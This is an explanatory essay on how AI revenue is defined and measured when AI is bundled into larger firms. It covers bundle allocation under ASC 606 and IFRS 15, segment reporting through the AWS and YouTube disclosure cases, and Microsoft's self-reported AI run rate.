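# Measuring the revenue that AI models generate when they are bundled into larger firms

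## What counts as AI revenue inside a larger firm

AI revenue is the money a firm earns from artificial-intelligence models, which are software trained on large amounts of data to write text and code, answer questions or make images. For a company that sells only access to such models, AI revenue is the company's total sales. But many firms that build or distribute AI also sell search advertising, office software or cloud computing (computers and storage that customers rent over the internet), and their customers often pay one price for a package that includes AI. How much of that price counts as AI revenue depends on which of several reasonable rules is used to divide it.

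Published totals for the whole industry differ widely. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026), by an independent analyst, compares four figures for 2025. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed 495 American business buyers and arrived at $37 billion of spending on generative AI. The sellers' own disclosures add up to $100–135 billion. The research firm IDC put spending on AI software, services and related hardware at $307 billion. Its rival Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion, of which $298 billion was smartphones with generative AI features and only $14.2 billion was AI models. Dubach explains that the four figures measure different things. Much of the gap comes from the perimeter, the list of products and customers included in a figure. Even Dubach's strictest total, a range of $63–73 billion labeled "audit-grade", includes unaudited dollar amounts that executives gave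 on earnings calls.

A single company can also change which products it counts in a revenue line. The Next Web (2026) reported that in September 2026 Microsoft removed GitHub's cloud services and the Security Copilot assistant from the line for Azure, its cloud business. Even if everyone agreed on which products to count, we would still need to divide payments that cover both AI and other products. A hypothetical firm shows how to divide them.

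Direct AI revenue is the money that outside customers pay for a separately priced AI product. A firm might sell an office suite for $30 a month, an AI assistant for $20, and the two together for $40. If 1,000 customers buy the bundle in one month and another 200 buy only the assistant, the firm receives $40,000 from the bundle and $4,000 in direct AI revenue. Direct revenue needs no formula, but a firm that sells through a cloud company must still decide whether to record the customer's whole payment or only its own share.

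The $40,000 from the bundle is harder to attribute. The firm can assign the assistant a share of the bundle's price by formula, which is called allocated revenue, or estimate what it would lose if the assistant did not exist, which is called incremental revenue. Suppose that without the assistant, 900 of the 1,000 bundle customers would have bought the suite alone at $30 and the other 100 would have bought nothing. The firm would then have collected $27,000, so the incremental revenue is $13,000, made up of an extra $10 from each of the 900 and the full $40 from each of the 100.

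Incremental revenue is probably what most people mean by AI revenue, but it is hard to measure because a firm's accounts don't show how many customers would have bought the suite without the assistant. The figure of 900 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If all 1,000 customers who bought the $40 bundle would have bought the $30 suite anyway, the incremental revenue is $10,000. If only 800 would have, it is $16,000. Incremental revenue can also be negative, because a firm that withdraws the plain suite and sells only the bundle may drive customers away. If 1,400 customers in total would have bought the suite, the assistant has reduced the firm's revenue by $2,000.

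Sales of the same product with and without AI may directly measure demand for the AI if customers know about both versions. Microsoft's personal Office subscription in Australia cost A$159 a year with its Copilot assistant and A$109 without. The country's consumer regulator, the ACCC, alleges in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that Microsoft hid the cheaper plan from existing subscribers until they began to cancel. If this is true, the number of people who paid the extra A$50 is a poor guide to how many wanted Copilot.

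The incremental revenues of a bundle's products also may not add up to the bundle's sales. Suppose that without the suite, 400 of the bundle customers would have bought the assistant alone, for $8,000 in total. The suite's incremental revenue is then $40,000 minus $8,000, or $32,000. Adding the assistant's $13,000 gives $45,000, which is more than the $40,000 of actual sales. The total is too high because the two products bring in more together than apart, and that extra money is counted once for each product. Allocated shares always sum to the price the customer paid, so they can be used in a set of accounts.

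AI can benefit a firm without being sold. If the firm uses its own model to answer support requests and saves $5,000 a month in wages, profit rises by $5,000 but revenue does not change, so the saving is not AI revenue under any of the definitions. A customer who was about to move to a rival's suite may also stay, at the old price, because the firm's suite includes the assistant. The firm records that customer's $30 as suite revenue, but it also counts as the assistant's incremental revenue, since the firm would otherwise have lost it.

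### How accounting rules divide a bundle's price

American companies record revenue under ASC 606, and companies in many other countries use IFRS 15. The American and international standard-setting boards developed the rules together, and their wording on bundles is nearly identical. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 15 Revenue from Contracts with Customers* (2014), a firm identifies the contract, lists its separate promises to the customer, works out the total price, divides that price among the promises, and records each part as revenue when it delivers. The division matters mainly for timing. A phone company that hands over a handset today and provides network service for two years has to know how much of the contract price it has already earned.

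The usual method divides the price in proportion to standalone selling prices, the prices at which the firm sells, or would sell, each item by itself. At the invented firm, the assistant's standalone price is $20 and the suite's is $30, so the assistant's share of the $40 bundle is 40 × 20/50, or $16. Across 1,000 customers, the firm counts $16,000 as AI revenue and the other $24,000 as suite revenue. The method splits the bundle's $10 discount in the same proportion, with $6 coming off the suite and $4 off the assistant.

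Some commenters on the drafts wanted managers to decide which item the discount belonged to, and others wanted to divide it according to profit margins. The boards preferred relative prices as the default because, according to the reasons the IFRS Foundation publishes with the standard, they bring "rigour and discipline" and make firms easier to compare. The boards accepted that the result would not always reflect the economics. A firm may put the whole discount on one item only if it has evidence from regular separate sales, and the boards expected such evidence mostly in contracts with three or more promises.

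The alternative that matters most for new AI products is the residual method. The firm subtracts the known prices of everything else in the bundle from the bundle's price and assigns the remainder to the item whose price it does not know. The assistant is therefore assigned $40 − $30, or $10 a customer, which makes AI revenue $10,000 and takes the entire discount out of the AI's share. If the assistant had a known price of $20 and the suite had none, AI revenue would be $20,000 and the discount would come out of the suite's share.

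A firm may use the residual method only if it sells the item to different customers at about the same time at such widely varying prices that none is typical, or if it has not yet set a price and has never sold the item separately. The invented firm meets neither condition, because its assistant sells steadily at $20.

Deloitte's *Determine the Stand-Alone Selling Price*, the accounting firm's guide to the American rule, uses two software sellers to illustrate how broad a range of prices must be to count as highly variable. The first makes 35% of its sales between $1,201 and $1,800 and 30% between $1,801 and $2,700, with the rest scattered above and below, so it may treat its price as highly variable. The second may not do so, because 65% of its sales fall between $1,201 and $1,800, which is concentrated enough to count as a price. The examples leave room for judgement when the share is between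 35% and 65%.

The method a firm uses can change when a new AI product gets its own price. Suppose the firm had at first offered the assistant only in the bundle, with no price of its own. It could have used the residual method and credited AI with $10,000 a month. Once it begins selling the assistant separately at a steady $20, it must use that observable price, and the figure becomes $16,000. Deloitte's guidance is that a firm applies such a change from then on, without restating earlier revenue. The bundle's AI revenue would therefore jump by 60%, even though the same 1,000 customers were still paying the same $40.

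The firm can increase allocated AI revenue further by raising the assistant's standalone price, which bundle customers do not pay. If that price goes from $20 to $30, the assistant's share of the bundle becomes 40 × 30/60, or $20, and allocated AI revenue rises to $20,000. Incremental revenue stays at $13,000, provided the same people would have made the same choices.

A firm may not presume that its list price is the standalone price. The best evidence is what similar customers pay when they buy the item separately, so a $30 list price that attracts no buyers is weak evidence. A firm also may not divide existing contracts again when its standalone prices change. This does little to limit the effect of a price change on monthly subscriptions, because new contracts quickly replace the old ones, but it slows the effect considerably for three-year corporate contracts. Deloitte also advises firms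 to check that they have enough separate sales for the price to be meaningful. However, neither rule gives a minimum number, and the firm sets the price.

### When no division is necessary

This assumes that the suite and the assistant are separate promises. An item counts as distinct if the customer can benefit from it, alone or with other readily available things, and if the promise to supply it is separately identifiable from the rest of the contract. Regular separate sales are good evidence that an item meets the first condition. The second condition fails if the customer is buying one combined thing to which the items are only inputs, as when a builder supplies both the bricks and the labour for a wall. The firm then treats the package as a single promise and does not divide the price between the items.

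Whether an AI feature is distinct from the product it is sold with is often a close call. The boards wanted firms to consider whether each item significantly affects the other. If only one needs the other in order to work, that is not enough to combine them. On that reading, an assistant that drafts text inside a word processor looks distinct if the word processor runs well without it. A product rebuilt around a model, so that neither part is much use alone, looks like one promise. *Accounting in the Age of AI*, a note from the American accounting firm Grassi, describes copilots and similar features as "often tightly integrated" into the main product and leaves the answer to each company's judgement.

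A firm may not need to divide revenue between two items even if they are distinct. The boards observed that it may account for them as one if it delivers both at the same time and pace and the result is the same. A monthly subscription to a suite and an assistant fits this description, since the firm earns $40 over the month whether it records one amount of $40 or two of $24 and $16. This is probably the most common kind of AI bundle, so quite possibly nobody inside the company has ever had to calculate the $16,000 for the accounts.

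Companies that want to show investors an AI figure define their own measures. For the quarter that ended in August 2025, Adobe (2025), which sells Photoshop and other creative software, reported more than $5 billion of "AI-influenced" recurring revenue and more than $250 million of "AI-first" recurring revenue. Recurring revenue here is the annual value of the subscriptions that customers hold. The first figure is about twenty times the second. Adobe defines the larger measure to include product offerings and tiers that AI features enhance. The smaller measure covers products that Adobe built around AI, so it is closer to direct revenue. In the invented firm, the equivalents would be roughly $44,000 and $4,000.

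The larger measure also grew suspiciously fast. One quarter later, in its letter to stockholders, Adobe (2026) put it at more than a third of its $25.2 billion in total recurring revenue, or at least $8.4 billion. Adobe's sales grew by 11% that whole year, or about $2.4 billion. New customers can hardly explain a rise of around $3 billion in three months. More likely, existing subscriptions came to count as AI-influenced. The narrower figure, AI-first recurring revenue, grew more believably. Adobe (2026) announced in June 2026 that it had tripled in a year and passed $500 million.

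### When the assistant is free

If the invented firm gives its assistant away to everyone, including people who don't buy the suite, and sells the suite for $30, its direct AI revenue falls to zero. Its allocated revenue also falls to zero, because the assistant's standalone price is zero and so none of the $30 is allocated to it. The boards' reasoning supports this result, since an incentive that a firm provides independently of a contract need not count as a promise under that contract.

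An AI assistant that a firm gives away can still generate incremental revenue. Suppose 1,000 people buy the firm's office suite at $30 a month, and 100 of them do so only because it works well with the free assistant. Without the assistant, the firm would lose $3,000 a month, all of which it records as office software sales. If the assistant attracts no buyers to the suite, the incremental revenue is zero.

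If the firm gives the assistant only to suite subscribers, at no charge beyond the $30, part of the $30 still counts as revenue from the assistant, provided the assistant is distinct. When the boards were drafting the rules, they decided that "free" items in a paid package, such as phone companies' handsets and carmakers' maintenance, are things "for which the customer pays" as part of the deal. Some respondents had argued that these items were marketing and that firms should record revenue only for the main product. With an estimated standalone price of $20, the assistant's share is 30 × 20/50, or $12 a customer, and $12,000 in all.

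The residual method would give zero here (30 − 30). But the boards noted that a distinct item cannot realistically have a standalone price of zero, because being distinct means having some value alone. In a Deloitte example, software normally sells for $500 to $2,400, but in a few contracts the residual method leaves only $0 to $50 for it, so the seller has to use another method for those contracts.

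The free assistant's allocated revenue is zero if everyone can use it and $12,000 if only subscribers can. It may have no allocated figure if the firm treats it as part of the suite or doesn't need to divide the price. If the assistant retains the same 100 customers in each case, its incremental revenue is always $3,000, so allocated revenue can understate or overstate incremental revenue.

A free period can also come before any revenue. *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, describes how existing subscribers in Britain got Copilot at no extra cost until their renewal date. Microsoft then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. Anyone measuring during the free months would have seen customers using the assistant but not paying extra for it.

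### Run rates, subsidies and internal prices

AI companies often announce a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year (one month's revenue times twelve, for example), not a year's audited revenue. If the invented firm launched its bundle in October and attributed $16,000 of revenue to AI in each of the last three months of the year, the bundle's AI run rate in December would be $192,000, but its AI revenue for the year would be $48,000.

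The gap between run rate and annual revenue is widest when sales are growing fast. By Dubach's figures, the AI developer Anthropic had a run rate of about $1 billion in January 2025 and about $9 billion at the end of the year. If the run rate had risen in a straight line, revenue for the year would have been about $5 billion, while steady percentage growth would have produced about $3.6 billion. A run rate is a good measure of current sales, but comparing a fast-growing company's run rate with another company's annual revenue makes the first company look far bigger than it is.

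A cross-subsidy exists when one business line pays costs, or gives up revenue, for the benefit of another. Whether a bundle involves one can depend on how the firm divides the revenue. Suppose the assistant costs $12 per customer per month to run, or $12,000 for the 1,000 bundle customers. If the firm allocates revenue by relative prices, the assistant receives $16,000 and makes a $4,000 profit. Under the residual method, it loses $2,000, and the suite appears to subsidize it. On incremental revenue of $13,000, it makes $1,000, ignoring the cost of supplying the suite to the extra 100 customers.

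Outsiders see such divisions only if the firm publishes them, which it would do mainly in its segment results. A segment is a part of a company whose results appear separately in the notes to its accounts. Its boundaries follow the internal reports that go to the top decision maker, usually the chief executive. If the invented firm's chief executive gets one report for all office products, the accounts may show $44,000 for a single segment and no separate figure for AI. A segment with "AI" in its name can also include a good deal that is not AI.

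The assistant might also come from a separate subsidiary that charges the office business a transfer price, which is the price one company in a group charges another. At $14 a customer, the subsidiary would record $14,000 of revenue for the bundle, another figure for the same assistant. The group's total revenue excludes this payment because it didn't come from an outside customer. The transfer price still affects how much profit each subsidiary reports and, when the two are in different countries, which government can tax that profit. Tax authorities therefore ask for an arm's-length price, the price unrelated parties would have agreed.

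The choice of figure matters especially to forecasters and legislators. Forecasters treat growth in AI revenue as a sign of how useful the models are becoming and how much money will be available to build the next ones. The invented firm could show them AI revenue from its bundle doubling, from $10,000 to $16,000 to $20,000, without any bundle customer paying more. Legislators use revenue to decide which companies a law should cover, and California has set a threshold of $500 million a year for AI developers. Suppose a law applied to firms with more than $18,000 a month in AI revenue but did not define the term. With the assistant priced at $20, the invented firm has $4,000 of direct revenue from people who buy only the assistant, whichever rule it applies to the bundle. The law would cover the firm if it used relative prices, which bring its total to $20,000, but not if it used the incremental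 measure ($17,000) or the residual method ($14,000).

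## Amazon Web Services and YouTube: when segment rules reveal a business

A company usually publishes its most detailed audited figures in the note on its segments. In the United States, that note follows ASC 280, which took effect in 1998 as SFAS 131. Many other countries use IFRS 8, which dates from 2009 and adopts the American approach almost unchanged. Amazon ran its cloud business for about nine years before publishing that business's sales, and Google owned YouTube for more than thirteen before doing the same. The rules allowed both delays, for reasons that matter for measuring AI revenue.

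### How a company finds its segments

A company first identifies its chief operating decision maker, the person or group that allocates resources among its businesses and judges how they perform. It then looks at the reports the decision maker regularly receives. A unit is an operating segment if it does business that can bring in revenue, separate financial information exists for it, and the decision maker regularly reviews its operating results. Sales to other parts of the same company count as revenue for this purpose. Most disputes are about the review of results, because it depends on who reads which internal report.

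The company may merge operating segments only if they have similar long-run economics, such as profit margins, and similar products, production methods, customers, distribution and, where it applies, regulation.

A segment needs its own entry if it reaches 10% on any one of three size tests, which cover revenue, profit and assets. The revenue test compares the segment's sales, including internal ones, with the combined sales of all segments, and the asset test works the same way. For the profit test, the company separately adds up the profits of its profitable segments and the losses of the others, then takes the larger total. A segment passes if its own profit or loss is at least 10% of that total. Segments that fail every test can go into an "all other" category, provided the segments with their own entries bring in at least 75% of the company's outside revenue.

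The profit figure that a company reports for each segment in the note is the one its decision maker uses, and the rules do not define it. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131* (Berger and Hann, 2003) lists the missing definition among the main criticisms of the American rule, along with the wide discretion that companies have in allocating costs internally.

A 2023 amendment to the American rule, ASU 2023-07, addresses part of that criticism. Companies must now disclose the significant expenses within each segment's profit, if the decision maker regularly receives them, and describe what makes up the remainder. They must also give the decision maker's title, and companies with only one segment must make all the same disclosures. The amendment did not change how companies determine their segments, so a business that was not reported separately before 2023 may still not be.

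A separate rule requires companies to report revenue from outside customers for each product or service, or each group of similar ones, even if they have only one segment. The rule does not require them to report profit, and each company judges which of its products are similar.

### Amazon's cloud

Until 2015 Amazon had two segments, North America and International, and it put sales from its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in a product line called "North America—Other", along with revenue from branded credit cards and other sources. That line came to $5.4 billion in 2014, according to Quartz's *Amazon is about to reveal one of its biggest secrets*. Fortune (2015) reported that Amazon had told outsiders AWS had a million business customers and a growth rate of 40%, "but growth from what number to what number was a closely held secret".

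Amazon (2015) first reported separate figures for AWS in April 2015. AWS had sold $1.57 billion in the first quarter, 7% of the company's total, and had made an operating profit of $265 million. The North American business made $517 million on more than eight times the sales. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, called AWS "a $5 billion business", while Redmond's *The Schwartz Report* (2015) cited a run rate of $6 billion. Both figures are fair because AWS had sold about $5.2 billion over the previous four quarters, and the latest quarter times four is $6.3 billion.

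Analysts estimated AWS's revenue well before Amazon disclosed it. VentureBeat reported that AWS's 2014 sales were $4.64 billion, against a Citi forecast of $4.6 billion. Carlos Kirjner of Sanford Bernstein estimated $4.5 billion, according to Quartz, which was only 3% too low. Amazon's "Other" revenue line, which included AWS, set a ceiling on these estimates. In the first quarter of 2014 the line was $1.204 billion, and Amazon's later figures showed that AWS accounted for $1.05 billion of it, or 87%. An analyst at Technology Business Research had projected 90%. Forecasts for 2015 were less reliable. Cowen and Company expected $5.9 billion, which was less than AWS's annualized sales in the first quarter of that year.

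Nobody had a comparable upper limit for AWS's profit. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan expected AWS to have negative margins, but its margin was 17%. An analyst at Macquarie called it "significantly more profitable than we expected", and Redmond noted that Amazon's share price jumped 15% on the news.

The 17% margin depends on Amazon's own definition of segment profit, which at the time excluded stock-based pay. That pay came to $407 million across the company in the quarter. If a third of it had gone to AWS staff (a hypothetical fraction, since Amazon did not publish the real one), the margin would have been about 8%.

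Amazon could have reported AWS separately at any time, and on size alone it probably should have done so earlier. In the first quarter of 2014 AWS had only 5% of Amazon's sales, but it made $245 million of the $535 million earned by the profitable segments. That is 46%, far above the 10% that the profit test requires. The test formally uses the full year, but a margin that wide leaves little doubt that AWS would have passed. Size is therefore very unlikely to explain why AWS was left out of the segment note. Merging it with online retail would have been hard to justify, because the two have so little in common. The most likely explanation is that Amazon did not treat AWS as an operating segment, because of how it organised its reports to Bezos. When the company announced the change, its finance chief, Tom Szkutak, gave no accounting reason. Fortune (2015) quoted him as saying only that it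 was "an appropriate way to look at our business in 2015".

Amazon's "Other" revenue line, which had once included AWS, later grew large again. Without AWS, it was $234 million worldwide in the first quarter of 2015. In *Are Amazon ads worth more than AWS?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans points out that it was over $20 billion for 2020 and consisted mainly of advertising. Amazon gave no profit figure for it.

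### YouTube and the letters to Alphabet

Google bought YouTube in 2006 and became part of a holding company, Alphabet, in 2015. Alphabet had one large segment, Google, and combined its small ventures, such as self-driving cars, under "Other Bets". In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed in the United States, asked whether YouTube was an operating segment that Alphabet had merged into Google.

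In its reply that August, Alphabet (2017) said that YouTube was not a segment. Alphabet's decision maker was Larry Page, its chief executive, who set a budget for Google as a whole. Sundar Pichai, who ran Google, divided the money among its products. Alphabet also argued that it did not need to split up its advertising revenue, then 87% of its sales, because advertisers were buying "a single underlying offering" wherever the advertisement appeared.

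The SEC then asked what information Page received. In October, Alphabet (2017) acknowledged that Page and the board received quarterly revenue figures for individual products, including YouTube. The SEC asked about profit in November, and Alphabet (2017) answered in December that neither Page nor the board regularly received profit or expense figures for YouTube. Pichai received those figures every quarter, in reports that did not go to Page.

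A common summary of the rule, quoted in Daring Fireball's *YouTube Is a $15 Billion-a-Year Business, Google Reveals for the First Time* (2020), is that a company should report a large business if its chief executive sees the numbers. Alphabet's narrower defence was that the numbers Page saw were revenue, whereas the rule covers operating results that the decision maker uses to allocate resources.

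Some details were hard to reconcile with this defence. YouTube's head was titled chief executive, which Alphabet explained as a matter of naming. In January 2017 the board received planned operating results for each Google product, which Page had already seen. Alphabet replied that this happened once a year, for information, after Page had approved Google's budget. The SEC staff also observed that Google accounted for nearly all of Alphabet's results, which makes it a little strange that the person allocating Alphabet's resources would not look at results within Google. Tubefilter reported that the agency nevertheless dropped the matter for the time being.

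Two years later the staff tried a different rule, Item 303, which did not depend on who read which report. It requires American companies to include in their filings a narrative discussion of whatever is material to understanding their results. The SEC (2019) told Alphabet that YouTube, mobile search and desktop search had different growth rates and margins, and that it should discuss them separately.

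Alphabet at first resisted, replying in November 2019 that many connected factors drove its advertising revenue, that isolating one of them accurately was difficult, and that it did not prepare most of its internal advertising figures to accounting standards (Alphabet, 2019). In December, Pichai, who received YouTube's quarterly profit, replaced Page as Alphabet's chief executive. The reports he received now determined the segments, which seriously weakened the 2017 defence. On December 20, Alphabet agreed to publish YouTube's advertising revenue. Dave (2020), in *Google parent Alphabet shared YouTube revenue after U.S. SEC request*, quotes its explanation that it was responding to the SEC's comment even though there had been "no significant changes to our advertising business". Alphabet also offered growth figures for Google Cloud, which it did not believe it had to disclose, but declined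 to separate mobile from desktop search. The SEC (2020) closed its review in February.

It is hard to say how much the change of chief executive contributed. Alphabet credited the SEC's letter, which predated the change. But the company had rejected the same request only four weeks before agreeing to it.

On February 3, 2020, Alphabet (2020) reported YouTube advertising revenue of $15.1 billion for 2019, about 9% of the company's sales, and Google Cloud revenue of $8.9 billion, or 5.5%. It also gave both figures for the two previous years. The YouTube number excluded subscriptions and other income, which Alphabet reported under "Google other". Pichai put this income at a run rate of $3 billion on that day's call with investors, according to Rev's transcript, *Alphabet/Google Q4 2019 Earnings Call*.

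Outside estimates of YouTube had been much worse than those of AWS. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Alphabet Q4 results miss targets but YouTube impresses* (2020) reports that the research firm eMarketer had forecast $11.38 billion for 2019, which was 25% too low. Reuters' *Alphabet shares fall as Google misses on sales, YouTube revenue disappoints* (2020) mentions rough estimates as high as $25 billion, which was 65% too high. An analyst at Needham & Company had predicted about $30 billion in sales, according to Business Insider, and valued YouTube at $300 billion on that basis. Adding subscriptions to the reported revenue would close only a small part of the gap with that prediction.

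Analysts who followed YouTube had less information than those who followed AWS, though they were probably no less able. AWS made up 87% of its reported revenue line, so even a careless guess would have been close. YouTube's advertising was 13% of a $113 billion line called "Google properties", which also included search, so the total ruled out almost no estimate of YouTube's share. The revenue of an AI product inside a large advertising or software segment is similarly hard to estimate.

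In its 2020 disclosure, Alphabet still did not report profit for YouTube or Google Cloud, because neither was a segment. It did report an operating result for Other Bets, which had revenue of $659 million, although YouTube's advertising revenue alone was 23 times as large. A year later, Alphabet made Google Cloud a segment but left YouTube inside a larger one.

### Why companies leave businesses out

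Managers usually defend this kind of secrecy by arguing that disclosure would hurt shareholders. If a company reveals that a business earns unusually high profits, rivals may enter the market or customers may demand lower prices. The board that wrote the American rule heard this argument and refused to grant an exemption for competitive harm, reasoning that companies would use it to avoid the rule altogether.

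The 1998 rule change gave researchers a way to test the defence. The previous American rule, SFAS 14, had required segments by industry, and many companies reported only one. When the new rule took effect, they had to restate the previous year under it, which showed what they had left out. In *Managers' motives to withhold segment disclosures*, Botosan and Stanford (2005) studied companies that went from one segment to several. The concealed businesses tended to be profitable and in less competitive industries than the company's main business. The study found no evidence that these companies had been hiding poor performance, and some had looked weaker than their competitors when they were not.

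That supports the managers' account, at least of their motives. It also fits AWS, which was profitable even though some analysts had thought it was losing money. A later study of the international rule, *The Impact of the Management Approach on Segment Reporting*, provides similar evidence, since disclosure fell most at companies with more profitable segments.

Restated accounts show only what companies disclosed once the rule changed, and companies may have gone on combining businesses afterwards. Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) avoided this problem by using confidential data that American companies give to the Census Bureau about individual plants. They grouped each company's plants by detailed industry code and checked whether each group appeared as a segment in the published accounts or was combined into a larger one. Companies were more likely to combine a group with others when reporting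 it separately would have helped competitors, when it would have exposed conflicts between managers and shareholders, such as money going to a weak division, and when the rules left more room for judgement. The link with such conflicts appeared only among companies that reported several segments. However, industry codes do not necessarily match how a chief executive divides up the business, and plant data reveal little about software.

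The reply to the competitive-harm defence rests on that second motive, that secrecy can protect managers from their own shareholders. *Managerial Empire Building and Firm Disclosure* tested this using the 1998 rule, which also allowed companies to stop publishing profit by region. Those that stopped went on to expand their foreign sales faster, at lower foreign profit margins, than those that continued, and the market valued them less. These differences did not exist before 1998 and did not extend to domestic operations, which makes a general difference between the two groups a less likely explanation. Huang, Wang and Etteredge (2011), in *Strategic revelation of differences in segment earnings growth*, found evidence of both motives. Companies with more to fear from competitors, or with greater conflicts between managers and shareholders, showed smaller differences in earnings growth between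 their segments, while companies that relied more on outside financing showed larger ones.

AWS is at best weak evidence for competitive harm. Microsoft, IBM and Google were all expanding in cloud computing before Amazon published AWS's results, so secrecy had not kept them out. It may have slowed them by some unknown amount, since rivals who believed the margins were negative had less reason to hurry.

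If a company gives no figure for its AI products, they may be earning more than it wants rivals to know, or so little that it doesn't want shareholders to know. They may also be too small to report. The omission alone doesn't show which explanation is right, which makes AI revenue hard to estimate.

### A model that every division uses

AWS and YouTube each had their own customers and managers, and their parent companies tracked their sales internally. A general-purpose AI model may have none of these. Suppose a company develops a model in a central laboratory and uses it to rank advertisements, answer questions in its office software and run customer support, without charging separately for any of it. A laboratory that earns no revenue, or only incidental revenue, is not an operating segment, however much it costs to run, so the 10% tests never apply to it.

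The laboratory could become a segment if the divisions paid it for the model, since internal sales count, but the rules do not require them to pay. According to Amazon's *Segment Information*, a note in its accounts, the company has no sales between its segments and allocates operating costs to them by usage. That system would spread a shared model's costs across the segments, and its benefits would appear as retail or cloud revenue. If Amazon's chief executive regularly received figures for each segment's AI computing costs, the 2023 amendment could reveal some of those costs, but none of the revenue.

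The duty to report sales by product doesn't help much either, because customers are buying advertisements and subscriptions rather than the model. The remaining option is the narrative discussion of results, which is how the SEC obtained YouTube's revenue. Alphabet's objection that it could not isolate one cause of growth was unconvincing for YouTube, because Alphabet's managers already received a YouTube revenue figure every week. The objection is much stronger for a shared model, because investors would want the model's incremental revenue, which no internal report contains unless someone has run an experiment or made an estimate. Such a company can comply with the segment rules whether it publishes an AI revenue figure of its own design or none at all.

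## Microsoft: a self-defined AI run rate

Microsoft defines its own AI revenue figure and publishes it only in some quarters. On the October 30, 2024 earnings call, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company's AI business was on track to pass a run rate of $10 billion in the next quarter (Microsoft, 2024). No earlier Microsoft business had reached that level as quickly. In January 2025 he put the run rate at $13 billion. In April 2026 Microsoft reported a run rate of $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier.

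Microsoft has apparently never published a list of the products behind these figures. Nadella called the first one "all-up", which suggests it covered AI sales across the whole company. That would probably include the AI models and computing power that customers rent through Azure, Copilot subscriptions for office workers, and GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers. He did not explain how Microsoft split the price of a bundle between AI and other products, or whether the run rate was one month's revenue times twelve or one quarter's times four. The label also changed from "annual revenue run rate" in 2024 to "ARR" in 2026, which can mean either annualized run rate or annual recurring revenue. Many Azure customers pay for what they use instead of subscribing, so the two measures could give quite different totals. All three figures are unaudited, because auditors examine a company's financial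 statements and not its executives' remarks on calls.

Nadella made the $10 billion forecast in October, a month into the quarter it covered, and the result he announced in January was 30% higher. Demand may have grown faster than Microsoft expected, or he may have been cautious, since he promised only that the business would "surpass" $10 billion. Microsoft may also have counted more products in January than in October. It hasn't published which products it counts, so outsiders can't tell which of these explains the gap.

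Nadella seems to have given no new figure for more than a year after that. Microsoft opened its October 2025 call with cloud revenue instead (Microsoft, 2025) and did the same the following January (Microsoft, 2026). Weak growth is unlikely to be the reason, because an increase of 123% to $37 billion implies a run rate of about $16.6 billion in early 2025, well above the $13 billion of the quarter before.

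On the July 2026 call, Microsoft (2026) again left the AI run rate out of its prepared remarks, and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, doesn't mention one either. The latest figure therefore seems to be the $37 billion, which presumably describes the first three months of 2026. A company that chooses when to publish a number can skip bad quarters, though there is no sign in these figures that Microsoft did.

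Azure probably accounted for more than half of the first figure. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said in October 2024 that AI services had contributed about 12 of Azure's 33 percentage points of growth. Revenue that Microsoft published later suggests that Azure's sales that quarter were roughly $16 billion, up from about $12 billion a year earlier. Twelve points of growth on $12 billion is about $1.4 billion a quarter, or nearly $6 billion a year, not counting any AI revenue Azure already had a year earlier. In her prepared remarks on Azure in July 2026, Hood did not say how much of its growth came from AI.

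### How Microsoft sells Copilot

Businesses that subscribe to Microsoft 365, which includes Word, Excel and email, can add Copilot for an extra charge per user, all of which is direct AI revenue. Microsoft launched the add-on at a list price of $30 per user a month. By July 2026 it had sold more than 30 million seats (paid licences for one user each), which would bring in about $10.8 billion a year if every customer paid the list price. The real amount is probably lower, because large customers tend to negotiate discounts. Microsoft also had fewer seats in the quarter used to calculate the $37 billion run rate, so Copilot seats must have made up well under a third of that figure.

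Microsoft also sells Copilot inside more expensive plans. In spring 2026 it launched E7, which combines Copilot with three other products: E5, an existing premium plan; Entra, which manages employees' logins; and Agent 365, which keeps track of a company's AI agents. Hundreds of large customers bought millions of E7 seats in the first two months. Microsoft has not said whether it counts the whole price of E7 as AI revenue, only the share allocated to Copilot, or only the amount customers pay above the price of E5.

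Microsoft's accounting policies require judgement about how to divide a bundle's revenue. According to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the SEC, the company typically has more than one standalone selling price for the same product, depending on factors such as the customer's size and region. It treats Office 365's desktop programs and cloud services as a single promise because they depend so heavily on each other. The policies don't mention Copilot, but if Microsoft treated it as part of the same promise, the accounts would not need a separate amount for it. The run rate is not an accounting figure, so Microsoft can divide bundles differently when calculating it.

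Household plans raise the same problem. Microsoft added Copilot to them and raised their prices, which led to the Australian and British cases over what it had told subscribers. In the quarter to June 2026, revenue from consumer subscriptions rose 24% while the number of subscriptions rose 7%, so Microsoft was earning about 16% more from each one. Part of that gain came from the previous year's price increase. How much of the increase is incremental AI revenue depends on whether Microsoft could have raised prices without adding Copilot.

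Usage charges are much easier to classify, because a customer who pays for each task is paying for little besides AI. Microsoft began billing for GitHub Copilot by usage in June 2026, and in July it added usage charges to Copilot Cowork, which carries out multi-step office tasks. As this kind of billing spreads, the AI run rate should depend less on how Microsoft divides revenue from bundles. It may also become more volatile, since customers can cut their usage from month to month.

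### Two changes to the reporting lines

Microsoft changed its reporting segments in August 2024 and again in September 2026. Moving products between segments shouldn't change a company-wide AI figure, but it changes the published numbers outsiders can use to check that figure.

In 2024 the company kept its three segments and moved products between them. Business versions of Windows had been in the personal computing segment, and Azure's revenue line had included some security and data-analysis subscriptions that Microsoft sells per user. Both went to Productivity and Business Processes, the segment that contained Office and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Azure was left closer to a business that charges for usage. Microsoft restated two earlier years, fiscal 2023 and 2024, for segment revenue, operating income and product revenue, so growth rates remained comparable. (Its fiscal years end in June.)

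The 2026 change replaced the three segments with two, "Agents and Infra" and "Devices and Consumer". Microsoft also promised to publish Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter, after previously giving mainly growth rates, and narrowed what counts as Azure. According to eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026), GitHub's cloud services, other services for developers and Security Copilot moved to the line for Microsoft 365's business subscriptions, and health-care services moved to a line called Industry solutions. Nadella described what remained in Azure as "more purely our consumption-based platform and infrastructure business", The Next Web reported.

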